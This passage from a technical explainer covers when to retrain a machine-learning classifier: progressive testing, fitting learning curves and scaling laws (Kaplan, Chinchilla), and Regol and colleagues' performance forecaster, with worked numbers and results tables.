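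### Testing each batch before training on it

The company can test its current model on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data. This practice, sometimes called progressive testing, produces one point on the learning curve each month and uses every label for both testing and training. The held-out bound applies to each score, with the time-uniform correction if the company checks the scores every month.

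Scoring old models on the same batch as the current one makes comparisons more precise. With an error rate of 8% on 10,000 messages, a large-sample 95% interval for one model is ±0.53 points. The interval for the difference between two models' error rates is ±0.75 points if they are scored on different batches, and ±0.44 points if they are scored on the same batch and disagree on 5% of the messages.

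Monthly gains soon become smaller than this. Suppose that the test error after k months is

6% + 3%/√k

This gives 9% for January's model and about 8.1% for February's. The second batch brings a gain of 0.88 percentage points, which one fresh batch is enough to confirm. The eleventh brings a gain of 0.044 points. If the models trained with and without the eleventh batch disagree on 5% of messages, confirming that gain takes about a million fresh labels, or more than eight years of the company's labelling.

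### Fitting the learning curve

Instead of testing each gain separately, the company can fit a curve through all its test results and read the next gain from it. A standard choice is a power law with a floor,

test error at n examples = E + B/n^β

where E is the error that remains with unlimited data. Corinna Cortes and colleagues used this form in 1994 to predict which classifiers deserved the limited computing time available for large training runs. The company does not have to wait for several months of results. It can train on random subsets of the data it already has, test each model on messages outside its subset, and fit the curve to those scores.

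With three sample sizes n, 2n and 4n and test errors r₁, r₂ and r₃, the calculation takes one line. Each doubling multiplies the gain by the same factor, 2^(−β), so the predicted gain from the next doubling is

(r₂ − r₃)² / (r₁ − r₂)

The ImageNet results of Shen and colleagues allow a test of the method. Training from scratch on two tenths of the images gave a test error of 38.9%, compared with 33.3% for three tenths and 28.1% for five tenths. The curve through these three points has β = 0.67 and E = 15.4%.

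| Step | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 tenths | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 7 to 8 tenths | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 8 to 10 tenths | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

The predictions are within half a point of the measurements.

The forecast of the next gain is much more reliable than the estimate of the floor. If the second test error had been 33.1% instead of 33.3%, which could easily happen by chance between runs, E would rise from 15.4% to 18.7%, but the predicted gain from eight tenths to ten tenths of the data would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1 percentage points. Three test errors determine the three constants exactly, so the company needs more than three to check whether the curve fits.

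Extrapolating with a power law fails when the learning curve has a different shape. In Seldin's example the test error falls exponentially, from 0.303 at 10,000 draws to 0.184 at 20,000 and 0.068 at 40,000. The power law through these points predicts an impossible test error of −0.046 at 80,000 draws, where the true value is 0.009. Loog and colleagues cite theoretical work from the 1990s in which a learning curve can have several sudden drops, and a fit to the flat part before a drop would not predict it.

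The company can also calculate a retraining schedule directly from a fitted curve. This example uses the earlier curve, 6% + 3%/√k, with α = 0.01, a current model from month 10, and twelve dates from month 11 to month 22. Retraining in month 11 and keeping that model to the end would save 0.044 points for twelve months, or 0.53 point-months, which is less than the retraining cost of 1 point-month. Waiting until month 15 would save 0.17 points for eight months, or 1.39 point-months. The best schedule retrains once, in month 15, because a second retraining would cost more than it saves.

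The rule of Regol and colleagues is much less informative here, even with the true gain as L.

| Value of L | Size of L | Most retrainings in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Excess-risk bound at 100,000 messages | 4.0 points | 12 |
| The same bound divided by 21 | 0.18 points | 10 |
| True gain from the next batch | 0.044 points | 8 |
| Direct calculation from the curve | not needed | 1 |

The rule allows far too many retrainings because it assumes that every batch could bring the full L and that the last model could be both very new and in use for a long time. Regol and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on a synthetic dataset. With the largest change they observed between consecutive models, the rule excluded all retraining only when α exceeded 0.96, while the best schedule stopped retraining at about 0.5.

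### Scaling laws

For large language models, developers have measured learning curves across wide ranges of data, and call the fitted formulas scaling laws. Regol and colleagues recommend them as a source of L. They quote a law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which the loss in nats per token depends on the number of training tokens n:

loss = (n / (5.4 × 10¹³))^(−β)

The main text gives the exponent β as 0.5, but the appendix gives it as 0.095. Only the appendix's value is plausible. At 100 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.8 nats, which is in the usual range for a language model. A β of 0.5 gives 23 nats, about twice the loss of guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

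| Increase in data | Fall in loss, β = 0.095 | Fall in loss, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 6.4% | 29% |
| 900% | 20% | 68% |

If the loss is 2 nats, 10% more data lowers it by 0.018 nats with the correct exponent and by 0.093 nats with the misprinted one. A developer who used the larger figure would overestimate the benefit of retraining about fivefold.

This law has no floor, so it predicts that the loss eventually falls to zero. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a different form in 2022 with their Chinchilla model. They trained over 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

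loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the model stays the same size, new data shrink only the last term. A floor also changes the meaning of the exponent. If the last term is a quarter of the total loss and has an exponent of 0.4, the total loss initially falls as if it followed a pure power law with an exponent of 0.1. Exponents from the two kinds of law are therefore not comparable.

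Later researchers questioned the Chinchilla fit because of its wide confidence intervals and its disagreement with Kaplan's results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and none of the five constants changed significantly.

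They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts by adding or subtracting a constant, which moved the exponent a from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor E from 1.57 to 1.90 nats. The data constants B and β varied only within their error bars. The estimated gain from more data therefore changes little even when the parameter counts are badly wrong, but the estimated floor changes a lot. If a model has a loss of 2 nats, more data and parameters together could lower it by at most 0.43 nats with the lower floor, or 0.10 nats with the higher one.

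These tests reuse the original measurements and distort only the parameter counts, so they cannot reveal errors in the losses or the token counts. Scaling laws also describe the loss on the kind of text the developers measured, so a company with a classifier would have to fit its own curve, though it could use the same form, including the floor.

### Forecasting performance from past models

Regol and colleagues' own method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster, predicts the error rate of every possible future model on every future batch without relying on bounds or scaling laws.

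1. Before the planning period, the company trains models on a few successive batches and scores each on its own and later batches. In the main experiments this gives only 21 scores.
2. A linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients predicts the scores from the model's number, the batch's number, the time between the two, and the distance between the average features of the latest two batches.
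3. The method turns each prediction into a probability distribution between 0 and 1, with a spread that reflects the regression's errors.
4. On each date, it simulates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. New scores enter the regression as they arrive.

Regol and colleagues compared the forecaster with six distribution-shift detectors and three versions of CARA, an earlier method that accounts for costs. They also calculated the cost of the best schedule possible with perfect knowledge of the future. The table shows each total cost, effectively averaged over a range of values of α. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

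| Dataset | Best competing method | Forecaster | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Synthetic, moving inputs | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
| Synthetic, moving labels | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |
| Flight delays | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game critiques | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.737 | 3.050 | 2.497 |

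The forecaster is best on six of the seven datasets. It closes about half the gap to perfect foresight on electricity prices and wildlife photographs, but only about a twentieth on fake reviews. On electricity prices with α = 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average over eight dates and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 5.6 times and 83% for the schedule with perfect foresight. Using the 95th percentile of the cost gave better results than using the median on five of the six datasets where both were tried.

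The data in these experiments are not i.i.d., because their distributions shift over time. In all but the wildlife photographs, each batch is also separate from the last, so a new model trains on newer data but not more of it. The results show that a company can predict performance from few past scores when recency matters, but they do not measure how well the method predicts the gain from a larger sample.

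The regression would also need a change for that purpose, because it fits a straight line in the month number k, while a learning curve flattens as data accumulate. For the curve 6% + 3%/√k, an ordinary regression line through the first seven months falls by 0.28 percentage points a month, but the eighth batch lowers the error rate by only 0.07 points. By month 15 the line predicts an error rate of 4.7%, below the curve's floor of 6%, while the actual rate is 6.8%. Replacing k with k^(−β), where β comes from a fitted learning curve, would correct this and keep the rest of the method, including its allowance for uncertainty.
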